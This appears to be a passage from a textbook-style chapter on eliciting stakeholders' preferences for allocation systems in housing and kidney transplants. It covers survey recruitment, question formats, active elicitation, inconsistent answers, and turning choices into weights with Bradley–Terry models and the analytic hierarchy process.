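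The same could happen in a housing survey, if people who have been homeless for years ask only for a shelter bed because they have never seen anyone like them get a flat. But officials could also use this argument to dismiss any modest request. Vasanti's case suggests a fairer test, which is whether people change their minds once their circumstances change and then stand by their new view. A survey team can first describe all the available options, and can interview people who have left a situation as well as people still in it. If both groups give similar answers, there is less reason to suspect lowered expectations. Oregon's survey asked whether people had ever experienced each condition, so its comparison mixes people who have a condition now with people who had it in the past.

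### Finding, reaching and paying people

Recruitment starts with a list of everyone the rule affects, including people who are never scored. One practical way to build the list is to note who drops out at each step of the process, from needing the good to applying, being assessed, getting an offer and accepting it. A client database misses people who drop out early. In the Bay Area, older renters were less likely to apply for help. In Los Angeles, one policymaker said that street outreach teams reach fewer Hispanic people than their share of the homeless population would suggest.

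Oregon tried to reach a cross-section of adults by dialling random telephone numbers. It took about 4,500 calls to get 1,001 interviews. About a quarter of the people who answered refused to take part, and most of those hung up before giving any details, so nobody could tell how they differed from the people who were interviewed. Weighting the answers afterwards can make up for a low response from a group, but only if some of its members reply.

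Taking part in the survey did not guarantee that a person's preferences were understood. OTA found that 38% of respondents gave at least one logically inconsistent answer, such as rating a stomach ache as worse than the worst condition in the survey. The rate was 50% among people at or below the poverty line and 37% among those with higher incomes. The interviews lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and OTA suspected that some people couldn't follow the questions by telephone. The commission kept everyone who gave inconsistent answers; discarding them would have removed a disproportionate number of poor people. Testing the questions in person with the people likely to find them hardest would have been a better safeguard.

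The commission and a non-profit group also held 47 community meetings, which attracted more than 1,000 people. Roggin reports that 93% of attendees were white, 70% had been to college and a third had household incomes above $50,000. By comparison, a family of four with an income of $541 a month in 1988 earned too much to qualify for Medicaid. People who don't come to meetings or answer surveys may respond to an interviewer who visits a shelter, clinic or food bank, speaks their language and comes with someone they trust.

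Johnston and colleagues offered their interviewees a $100 gift card for 60 to 75 minutes, if their employers allowed it. Recipients should also be paid for their time and reimbursed for travel and childcare. The organisers should check whether the payment would reduce anyone's benefits. They also need to tell participants that their answers won't affect the payment or their place in the queue. It helps if the interviewer does not work for the agency that makes the allocation decisions.

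### Open online calls and crowd workers

An open online call is cheap, but it attracts people who already care about the issue or belong to an organised group. If 30% of affected people would put waiting time first, and they are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they will make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%, of respondents. This bias makes a minority view look like a majority one, and collecting 500,000 answers instead of 500 won't correct it. Some people may also answer more than once, and people without internet access can't answer.

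Open calls are easier to defend when almost everyone is affected. Das cites the Moral Machine project, which crowdsourced judgements about dilemmas that self-driving cars might face. Most people are passengers or pedestrians at some point, but far fewer will ever apply for supportive housing.

Crowd workers do small online tasks for pay on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They are quick to recruit, but payment per task rewards fast answers, and some workers may have software answer for them. Screening for relevant experience is unreliable because a paid survey open only to people who have been homeless gives others a reason to say they have been. Crowd workers are more useful for finding confusing questions than for setting weights for a service they have never needed.

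### What Los Angeles officials wanted

Johnston and colleagues recruited 13 policymakers through a contact at the Los Angeles agency that runs the housing system. Ten had advisory roles and three represented leading service providers. Four had worked as caseworkers or as matchers, who pair clients with housing, and two had been homeless.

The interviewer showed them results from a tool trained on the city's records. The tool assigns each person to a queue for permanent supportive housing, short-term rental help or services only, to maximise the number who leave homelessness. The developers estimated that about 300 more people would leave homelessness, an increase of 2%.

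Ten of the policymakers wanted people to stay involved in matching, with the tool as an additional source of advice. Many hoped it would reduce tedious work for caseworkers and limit human bias. Four proposed a different tool that would show caseworkers which housing their clients qualify for. Several distrusted the data any such system would learn from.

Policymakers disagreed about what racial fairness required. One version of the tool equalized the rates at which racial groups received permanent supportive housing, and the other equalized the rates at which they left homelessness. One policymaker preferred the first because past discrimination could distort predictions of who would leave homelessness. Another pointed out that not everyone needs permanent supportive housing.

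Four policymakers viewed AI matching more favourably after the interview, and one opposed it throughout. The presentation may have affected these opinions, since two of the study's authors had helped develop the tool.

The study cannot show what recipients want. For example, the tool's queues could let clients learn their place in line. Some officials feared that a wrong estimate would break clients' trust, or that people who learned they faced a ten-year wait might stop engaging with services. One was unsure about telling clients but said that, if homeless, they would want to know. These are guesses about how clients would react, and checking them requires asking people in the queue. Two of the policymakers were once homeless, but they can't speak for everyone who is homeless now, and Johnston and colleagues call for more work with that population.

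### Consultation that changes nothing

Even a well-recruited group may have no effect on the decision. Oregon's interviewers told people that their answers would help the commission plan future health programmes, but the final list used none of the survey data. According to testimony to Congress that Roggin quotes, the commissioners' personal judgements had already "overshadowed" the ranking by net benefit. Other forms of consultation had more effect. Community values guided the final adjustments, and the commission removed two entries after a public hearing where advocacy groups testified.

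An organisation may be right to reject stakeholders' answers, for example when they are prejudiced. But it should say before it starts which choices are open and who can overrule the result, and afterwards publish what it overruled and why. It can also measure stakeholders' influence by recalculating the ranking without their answers and counting how many positions in the ranking and funding decisions change. Oregon's test with a constant 0.5 is a reasonable way to check whether a consultation made any difference, though it was a poor measure of prejudice.

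## Choosing what to ask

Few stakeholders can write down a reward vector. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Many said that weighting attributes and adding them up came closest to how they decided, but could say only which attributes mattered more, not by how much. Surveys therefore ask simpler questions, and analysts work out the weights from the answers.

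| Question | What the answers reveal | Cost to the respondent | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people should come first? | How someone trades one attribute against another in a concrete case | Seconds per question, but often dozens of questions | Setting the weights in a score that ranks people |
| Which of two attributes matters more? | A rough order of priorities | Few questions, but abstract ones | Setting first weights once the rating scales are fixed |
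| Which of two policies has better results? | How someone values overall results, such as the number housed and the gaps between groups | A lot of reading, so about ten questions at most | Choosing among complete policies |
| Which definition of fairness should apply? | What someone thinks a system owes to different groups | Learning some statistics first | Checking or constraining a system |

Stakeholders can easily compare two people, but these comparisons don't show them the combined effect of their answers. Someone who always favours the patient with more years to gain may not realise that the resulting policy would rarely give a kidney to anyone over 70. Comparing policies by their results shows this effect but leaves out the individual cases.

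Asking people to compare attributes is the most ambiguous format, although US transplant officials have used it to help set the weights used to allocate organs. A person asked whether urgency matters more than waiting time might sensibly say yes if one patient has a month to live and the other a year, but no if the patients have eleven and twelve months and the second has waited ten years. The answers give usable weights only if respondents know what range each attribute covers.

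Keswani and colleagues also suggest asking respondents to fill in a missing value that would make two people's claims equal. Suppose patient A would gain 10 years of life and has waited 2 years, while patient B has waited 7. If a respondent says the claims would be equal if B gained 6 years, then five extra years of waiting are worth four years of life to that respondent. One such answer shows a trade-off that might otherwise take several comparisons to estimate, but answering takes more thought, and people can show different priorities when they fill in values than when they choose.

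### Active elicitation

With 25 candidate policies there are 300 possible pairs, far more than anyone will compare. Active elicitation uses each answer to choose the next question. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for officials who allocate housing in Los Angeles. In a small invented example, an official must choose among three policies, each rated from 0 to 1 on two results.

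| Policy | People kept housed | Equality between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Equal | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the official puts weight w on equality and 1 − w on housing. Then Efficient scores 1 − w, Balanced scores 0.7 and Equal scores w. At the start, w could be anything from 0 to 1.

Each answer rules out some weights. If the official prefers Efficient to Equal, then 1 − w must be greater than w, so w is below 0.5. With more attributes, the possible weights form a many-sided region instead of a line, and each answer cuts off part of it.

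The method then recommends the policy that does best in the worst remaining case, measured by either score or regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best available score under the same weights. With w between 0 and 0.5, Balanced has the higher worst-case score, because it always scores 0.7 and Efficient could score as little as 0.5. Efficient has the lower worst-case regret, at 0.2 when w is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for Balanced when w is 0. Vayanos and colleagues used regret for the housing study because it usually leads to less cautious recommendations.

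The method works out what it would recommend after each possible answer to a question. It then asks the question that leaves the smallest worst-case regret if the official gives the least helpful answer. Before any answers, Balanced is the safest choice, with a regret of up to 0.3. Asking the official to compare Efficient with Balanced might not reduce this, because if the official chose Balanced, w could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 1 and the regret could still reach 0.3. Comparing Efficient with Equal lowers the worst-case regret to 0.2 whatever the answer. If the official picks Efficient, one more question, comparing Efficient with Balanced, is enough to decide what to recommend. Some earlier methods chose the question that shrank the range of weights most, even if ruling out those weights made no difference to the recommendation.

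People make mistakes, so the method gives each answer a margin of error. With a margin of 0.1, preferring Efficient to Equal rules out only weights above 0.55. The margins for all the questions can't add up to more than a fixed total, so the method can tolerate mistakes when two policies have similar scores, but not when their scores are far apart. Respondents can also say they are indifferent, in which case the method keeps only the weights that give the two policies nearly equal scores.

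For the housing study, Vayanos and colleagues generated 25 policies, each a short decision tree that set a person's chances of getting permanent supportive housing, short-term rental help or services only. They described each policy by 17 attributes: one for how many people would still be housed after a year, two for how simple the policy was, and 14 for fairness, mostly results by race, age and gender. They estimated the results from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 US homelessness systems.

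In a test on 50 simulated respondents, the method found every respondent's best policy after seven questions when the answers were consistent. When the answers contained small errors, the policy it recommended ranked sixth or better out of 25.

These simulated officials had fixed weights and added up the attributes as the method assumes, so the test shows that the method picks questions well, but not whether real officials think this way. Comparing two policies with 17 figures each is also much harder for a person than for a simulation. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) describes an online platform built to try the method on real users, who compared policies for prioritising COVID-19 patients for scarce hospital resources.

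### Letting participants change the objective

In all these formats, the designer decides what the system maximises. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) proposes asking participants about that too. Each participant reports how much they value the goods and how much weight they give to other objectives, such as reducing inequality. These answers define a personal objective for each participant, and the system maximises the sum of those objectives.

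Their main case uses a standard economic model of people who dislike inequality. A person's value is their own benefit, minus α times the average amount by which others have more, minus β times the average amount by which others have less. Suppose there are two people and two possible allocations, one giving benefits of 10 and 4 and the other giving 6.5 to each. A designer who adds up benefits picks the first, since 14 is more than 13. If both people have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.1, the first allocation is worth

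(10 − 0.1 × 6) + (4 − 0.3 × 6) = 9.4 + 2.2 = 11.6

The equal allocation is still worth 13, so the system now picks it. The group loses 1 out of 14 by the designer's measure but gains 1.4 by its own.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the relative loss by the designer's measure grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, regardless of how many people take part. In some settings, the gain can exceed the loss by any factor. Some gain is expected, because the system maximises the measure used to calculate it. The limit on the loss is more useful to a designer who worries that consulting people will make the programme much less efficient.

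One person can still lose heavily. In the example, the first person's benefit falls from 10 to 6.5, and in the worst case the ratio of someone's old benefit to their new one grows in proportion to the number of participants. The second person also has a reason to exaggerate their dislike of inequality. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest answers, but their results are theoretical, and their main case involves divisible goods such as food, not organs or homes.

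### Which kind of fairness?

*Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024) studied fairness definitions by asking people to rate the fairness of software rather than choose a definition. The software predicts whether a transplant team will accept a kidney for a given patient. The researchers recruited 85 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 75. For each of ten donors, participants saw ten possible recipients, with the software's prediction and the surgeon's actual decision. They rated the software's fairness from 1 to 7, first overall and then between older and younger, female and male, and Black and other recipients.

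The researchers then estimated which mix of six fairness definitions best explained the ratings. The table shows the weights for four of them.

| Definition | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality: predictions match surgeons' decisions equally often in each group | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Predictive equality: the software wrongly predicts acceptance equally often in each group | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
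| Statistical parity: the software predicts acceptance equally often in each group | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Equal opportunity: among patients whose surgeons accepted, the software predicts acceptance equally often in each group | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

The ratings do not fully support Telukunta and colleagues' conclusion that the public cares most about accuracy equality and regards the software as reasonably fair. The software did well on accuracy equality and badly on equal opportunity, so anyone who rated it highly for any reason would seem to favour the first and ignore the second. Participants would also have struggled to see a failure of equal opportunity, because at most two of the ten patients could have received the donor's kidneys. The estimates also depend on the method's starting weights. In simulations, the method worked when these were random but not when they were equal.

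Telukunta and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 502 crowd workers that found a preference for equal opportunity. A clearer test would be to show people two systems, each fair by one definition and unfair by the other, and ask which they would rather use. Even then, accuracy equality would not protect patients from biased surgeons, because accuracy here means agreement with what the surgeons did.

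### The reasoning behind an answer

Methods that estimate weights usually assume that a person has stable weights and adds up the weighted attributes. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum. Some considered only whether a patient had dependants, so a parent of two had no stronger claim than a parent of one, whereas a standard model gives the second child the same weight as the first. Others counted waiting time only once it approached five years, when they thought staying on dialysis became more dangerous, or counted only young children.

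People also gave different reasons for using the same attribute. Some valued waiting time because they saw it as a sign of urgency, some because it meant years of suffering, and some because they thought the queue should be fair. A system that already measures urgency would count it twice if it also used the first group's weight on waiting time. Some people held heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. Evidence that the patient had stopped drinking might satisfy those worried about the kidney but not those who blamed the patient.

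Almost all the participants ruled out considering race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. Most also rejected the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, either because it was medically irrelevant or because it tied a person's treatment to their productivity. They disagreed about criminal records and dependants. Four participants changed their minds about an attribute while explaining their reasons, including one who had dismissed working hours and then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but it shows several ways a fitted weight can misrepresent what a participant thinks.

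### When people can't decide

Most surveys make people choose one of the options. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups of people 15 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also "flip a coin".

| Answer | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
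|---|---|---|
| The more popular patient | 751 (83%) | 581 (62%) |
| The less popular patient | 149 (17%) | 74 (8%) |
| Flip a coin | – | 275 (30%) |

Analysts often ignore undecided answers or count them as half a vote for each patient. Ignoring them would give the less popular patient 11% of the votes, and splitting them would give 23%. Among people who had to choose, that patient received 17%, and both differences from this figure were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70% of the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient had those people been required to choose.

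In a second study, 106 of 132 people chose to flip a coin rather than pick a patient at least once in 40 questions. McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations, including that the patients seemed too similar or that both seemed deserving, but no single explanation fitted everyone. Forced choices can also exaggerate trivial differences. When one patient had three drinks a week and an otherwise identical patient had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin flipped it. A model fitted to the forced answers would penalise the fourth drink even though most people didn't want it to decide who got a kidney.

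### When people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and attributes shuffled. Of the 52 participants in the larger of their two studies, all but five changed an answer at least once. Participants departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time on three controversial pairs and 1% or less on three easy ones.

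People were least consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims, and they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. The inconsistency on close calls supports Vayanos and colleagues' decision to allow for errors on them. It is also a problem for active elicitation, because the questions that narrow down the weights most are often close calls for the person answering.

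Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found similar rates in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The true rate could be higher if the people who dropped out were less careful.

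These changes affect the estimated weights as well as single answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs, compared with 77.7% for models of two different people. But models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89.3%, so much of the disagreement came from too few answers in each session. A shift of 0.05 in one weight replaced both recipients in the four-applicant example, and a single session of 60 questions may not be enough to estimate a weight that precisely.

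In the 404-person study, models of the least consistent people had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than models of the most consistent people. Some participants relied more on their most important attribute as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought. A designer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect those that come from reflection, but Keswani and colleagues point out that a designer can't tell which is which from choices alone.

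### Designing a survey that allows for doubt

Repeating some questions shows how far to trust the answers. The repeated pairs should include difficult ones, since people rarely change their minds about easy ones, and the survey should spread them over several days and shuffle their order. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 12% of the time, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to about 4%, but it triples the number of questions. If someone's preferences have changed lastingly, the survey team can instead show them their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Adding a measure of each person's consistency to a model does little. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) tried this with kidney survey data, and accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points in one test and fell by 0.7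 in another.

A "no preference" option is useful only if the analyst knows why someone chose it. Vayanos and colleagues' method treats indifference as a sign that two policies are about equally good, which would be wrong for someone who thinks both are unacceptable or doesn't want to be responsible for the choice. A short follow-up question can distinguish these reasons from finding the policies too similar or needing more information.

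Asking everyone for reasons takes time, but a survey team can interview a small group before writing the questionnaire. If several people consider only whether someone has dependants, not how many, the team can record dependants as a yes-or-no attribute. It can also ask a few respondents to explain their hardest choices, which may reveal whether a change of mind came from tiredness or reflection.

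Respondents should be able to reject an attribute before they see any pairs. In McElfresh and colleagues' survey, respondents who thought that age, drinking and dependants were all irrelevant could only choose a coin flip, and those who weren't given that option had no way to object. Analysts should record a rejection separately from a low weight, because a person may accept that an attribute predicts survival and still think it wrong to use. If half the respondents give criminal history a weight of 0.4 and the other half reject it, counting the rejections as zeros gives an average of 0.2 and hides the disagreement about whether it should count at all.

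## Turning answers into weights

A survey produces thousands of answers such as "patient A before patient B", which analysts need to turn into a few numbers that an allocation system can use. The Bradley–Terry model estimates those numbers from how often people choose each option. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) calculates them from respondents' ratings of how much more one attribute matters than another.

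### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each option i a positive score, p_i, and the chance that someone chooses i over j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If one patient has a score of 2 and another a score of 1, people should choose the first in two cases out of three. The analyst looks for the scores that make people's actual answers most likely.

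*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 answers about each pair. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score is set to 1.00. The best-fitting scores are then 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

| Pair | Observed choices out of 100 | Choices the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
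| a over b | 63 | 64 |
| a over c | 72 | 71 |
| b over c | 58 | 59 |

The fit is not exact because two free scores have to match three observed shares. People chose a over b at odds of 63 to 37, or 1.70, and b over c at odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38. Under the model, these odds multiply, so the odds of choosing a over c should be 1.70 × 1.38 = 2.35, or about 70 choices in 100. In the survey, people chose a over c 72 times in 100. No set of scores can fit all three shares, so the best fit spreads the error among them. It does match each patient's total. For example, people chose a 135 times out of 200, and the predictions for a also add up to 135. With only 100 answers per pair, chance alone could easily move a share by several points, so a two-point gap is not evidence against the model.

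The comparisons also have to connect the options. If a survey compares children only with children and adults only with adults, an analyst who scores each patient separately can't tell whether a child should come before an adult. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) conclude that the number of answers an analyst needs depends on how well the comparisons connect the options and how far the typical choice is from an even split.

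### From patients to attributes

Estimating a separate score for every possible patient soon becomes impractical. The attribute form of the model instead assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the differences between two people:

log(odds of i over j) = w1·(x_i1 − x_j1) + w2·(x_i2 − x_j2) + w3·(x_i3 − x_j3)

This is the weighted-sum reward from the beginning, with some randomness added to each choice. Statisticians know it as logistic regression.

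Suppose a respondent's weights are 3 for need, 1.5 for expected benefit and 0.5 for closeness. In the four-applicant example, A rates 0.6 higher than C on need, 0.6 lower on benefit and 0.4 lower on closeness. The log-odds of choosing A over C are 1.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so this respondent would choose A about 67% of the time. Dividing the weights by their total of 5 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the need-heavy reward vector.

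Another respondent, with weights of 12, 6 and 2, has the same reward vector but would choose A 94% of the time. The ratios between the weights show a person's priorities, and their overall size shows how consistently the person follows them. Under the model, inconsistency is greatest on close calls, which is also where Boerstler and colleagues found it.

### A survey about kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues tried the whole process on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They recruited crowd workers on Mechanical Turk and called the work a proof of concept, because a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors.

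Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. People most often wanted it to consider age (80 mentions, against 10 for leaving it out), health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 against 5), and general health (44 against 9). The researchers kept only these three, leaving out dependants, which came next (18 against 5). Their instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Open questions also miss attributes that people would accept but don't think of. Only nine people suggested considering criminal records, and the researchers acknowledge that more might have agreed if asked directly.

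The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged every pair, giving 8,092 choices.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons in which people chose this profile | Bradley–Terry score |
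|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Comparing profiles that differ in only one attribute shows how much that attribute affects the score. Being 30 instead of 70 multiplies a patient's score by 9 to 14, depending on the other two attributes. Being a rare drinker multiplies it by 6 to 10, and not having had cancer by 3 to 4. The attribute form replaces each range with a single factor, roughly 11 for age, 8 for drinking and 3.5 for cancer. The weights are the logarithms of these factors, about 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2.

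Those weights apply only to the differences that the survey described. The weight for age covers a gap of 40 years and would presumably have been smaller if the older patient had been 50 rather than 70. Because the survey used only two ages, the answers can't show whether priority should fall steadily between 30 and 70 or drop sharply near the end. Someone would have to choose a rating scale for age before using the weight in an allocation score.

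### Using the scores to break ties

Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Participants had only compared one patient with another, so their answers couldn't show whether two patients with a popular profile should come before three with a less popular one. The researchers' algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

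A tie can arise with just three patient–donor pairs. In one pair, the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B. In the other two, the patients have type B and the donors have type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, and two patients get kidneys either way. The algorithm uses the scores to choose which type B patient is left out.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. Both versions matched about 62% of the pairs that joined the exchange. Every profile had about the same chance without the scores, but with them the algorithm matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

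### When only the order matters

The top profile's score is more than four times the second profile's, and Freedman and colleagues doubted that such gaps should affect decisions. They repeated the simulation with evenly spaced scores in the same order (1, 0.999, and so on down to 0.993). The algorithm matched each profile about as often as before. Other sets of scores in the same order also made little difference.

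This happened because many ties are between one patient and another, so only the order of the scores matters. The size of the scores can matter when the choice is between groups. Suppose one set of swaps would help the patients ranked first and last, and another would help those ranked second and third. The first set has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.339), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced scores (1.997 to 1.993). Such cases evidently had little effect on the simulated results.

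The finding does not apply to weights on attributes, because a weighted sum lets strength on one attribute offset weakness on another for every candidate. In the four-applicant example, raising the weight on need from 0.46 to 0.51 replaced both recipients, even though need, benefit and closeness kept the same order of importance. A survey that reliably established only which attribute matters most would not be enough to decide who gets either place.

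### The analytic hierarchy process

In AHP, respondents rate how much more important one attribute is than another, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a respondent rates urgency over survival after a transplant at 3, urgency over distance at 5, and survival over distance at 3. The analyst puts these ratings in a table and fills in the reverse comparisons as reciprocals, such as 1/3 for survival over urgency.

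| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.637 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.258 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.105 |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of the product of its three entries. For urgency, the product is 1 × 3 × 5 = 15, and its cube root is 2.466. The three means add up to 3.871, and dividing each by this total gives the weights.

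These answers contradict one another. If urgency matters three times as much as survival, and survival three times as much as distance, then urgency should matter nine times as much as distance, but the respondent said five. The weights are a compromise, in which urgency counts 2.5 times as much as survival and 6.1 times as much as distance. Analysts usually measure the contradiction with a consistency ratio, which compares it with the average for random answers. The ratio here is about 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.1, so most analysts would accept the answers. Yet if the respondent had said nine instead of five, the weight on urgency would have been 0.69 instead of 0.64, which can be enough to change who gets a place.

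The wording of the scale can affect the weights more than the contradictions do. On the standard scale, 3 stands for "moderately" more important and 5 for "strongly", but a respondent who chooses these words may not mean exactly three or five times as important. If the analyst recorded the same words as 2 and 3, the weight on urgency would fall to 0.54.

AHP can produce weights from one person's three answers, whereas Bradley–Terry needs many answers and some disagreement among them. If everyone always chose patient a, the best-fitting score for a would be infinite.

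### What the scores do not measure

A Bradley–Terry score reflects how predictable a choice is, not how much is at stake. Suppose 99 out of 100 people would give a kidney to a patient who would gain 11 years of life rather than to an otherwise identical patient who would gain 10. The first patient's score would be 99 times the second's, though few people would say that 11 years are worth 99 times as much as 10. Freedman and colleagues likewise note that the scores of their top two profiles do not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

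If people never make mistakes, their choices between outcomes may show which outcome they prefer but not by how much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a choice between a safe action and a gamble. As an illustration, suppose a transplant has an even chance of success or failure, where failure is worth −10 and staying on dialysis is worth 0. On average, operating is better than dialysis if success is worth 11, but worse if success is worth 9. In both cases, people would rank success above dialysis and dialysis above failure, so no number of such answers would show whether to operate. The survey would have to ask about the gamble itself, for example whether a transplant with a 50% chance of success is better than staying on dialysis.

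The scale of the scores is also arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten changes none of the predictions, so a score of 0.236 is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same fit. An organisation can't add it to points for blood type or waiting time without deciding how much weight to give a unit of each.

Pooling answers from many people adds the assumption that they share one reward and differ only by chance. If 70 out of 100 people choose a over b, all 100 might lean slightly towards a, or 70 might be certain of a and 30 equally certain of b. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers alone cannot identify different types of respondent, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three options. Keeping each person's answers together helps in practice. Freedman and colleagues had 28 answers from each participant and could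 have compared individuals before pooling their answers.

### When people don't choose the way the model assumes

Bradley–Terry scores can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Cycles can arise when people sensibly ignore small differences. For example, someone might ignore any difference in life expectancy of less than three years and then favour whoever has waited longer. Seven of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed dismissed small differences between patients or gave them low priority.

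| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 |
| B | 12 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 3 |

This person chooses B over A and C over B because the patients in each pair would gain a similar number of years, so the person chooses by waiting time. But A would gain four years more than C, so the person chooses A over C. Each choice follows a clear rule, but no set of scores can reproduce all three.

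Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the answers don't fit the model, fitting it produces the closest match, weighting each pair by how often the survey asked about it. The choice of questions can therefore affect the scores even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. If the survey asks about each pair equally often, all three options get the same score. If it asks about the first two pairs 1,000 times each and the third only 100 times, the scores are about 1.00 for a, 0.74 for b and 0.55 for c. The model then predicts that 65% of people prefer a to c, although 60% prefer c to a. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a four-option example in which direct comparisons between two groups of options favour one group on average, but the fitted scores favour the other. Both examples are artificial, but they give analysts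 a reason to compare the model's predictions with the raw shares for each pair.

A model can also predict well and still misdescribe how people decide. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the answers of 55 people from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. It compared two models fitted to each person's answers. One was the standard attribute model. The other was more flexible, learning a curve for each attribute and adding up the results, so in effect it learned the rating scales as well as the weights. On answers not used for fitting, the two were about equally accurate, at 90% each in one study and 89% and 90% in the other.

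The curves nevertheless showed patterns that the standard model missed. For one participant, having one dependant instead of none mattered much more than having two instead of one, and the years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants. The standard model correctly found that this person cared about dependants and drinking and largely ignored past crimes. But it assumes each attribute has a linear effect, so it would overvalue a second dependant. The error would barely show in a survey that compared few parents with each other, but an allocation system might have to choose between two parents every day.

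### Judging what happened or what comes next

A bigger error can occur when people compare sequences of events. Most methods assume that people add up the reward in each sequence. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far each sequence departs from the best available decisions, a quantity they call regret. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second has the lower reward so far because of the scrape, but most people would probably prefer it.

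To compare the two assumptions, the researchers taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars, then asked them to choose between pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. The regret model assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made, compared with 54% for the model that adds up rewards and 50% for guessing. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal play more often when the samples of these choices were small, though both models always did well with large samples.

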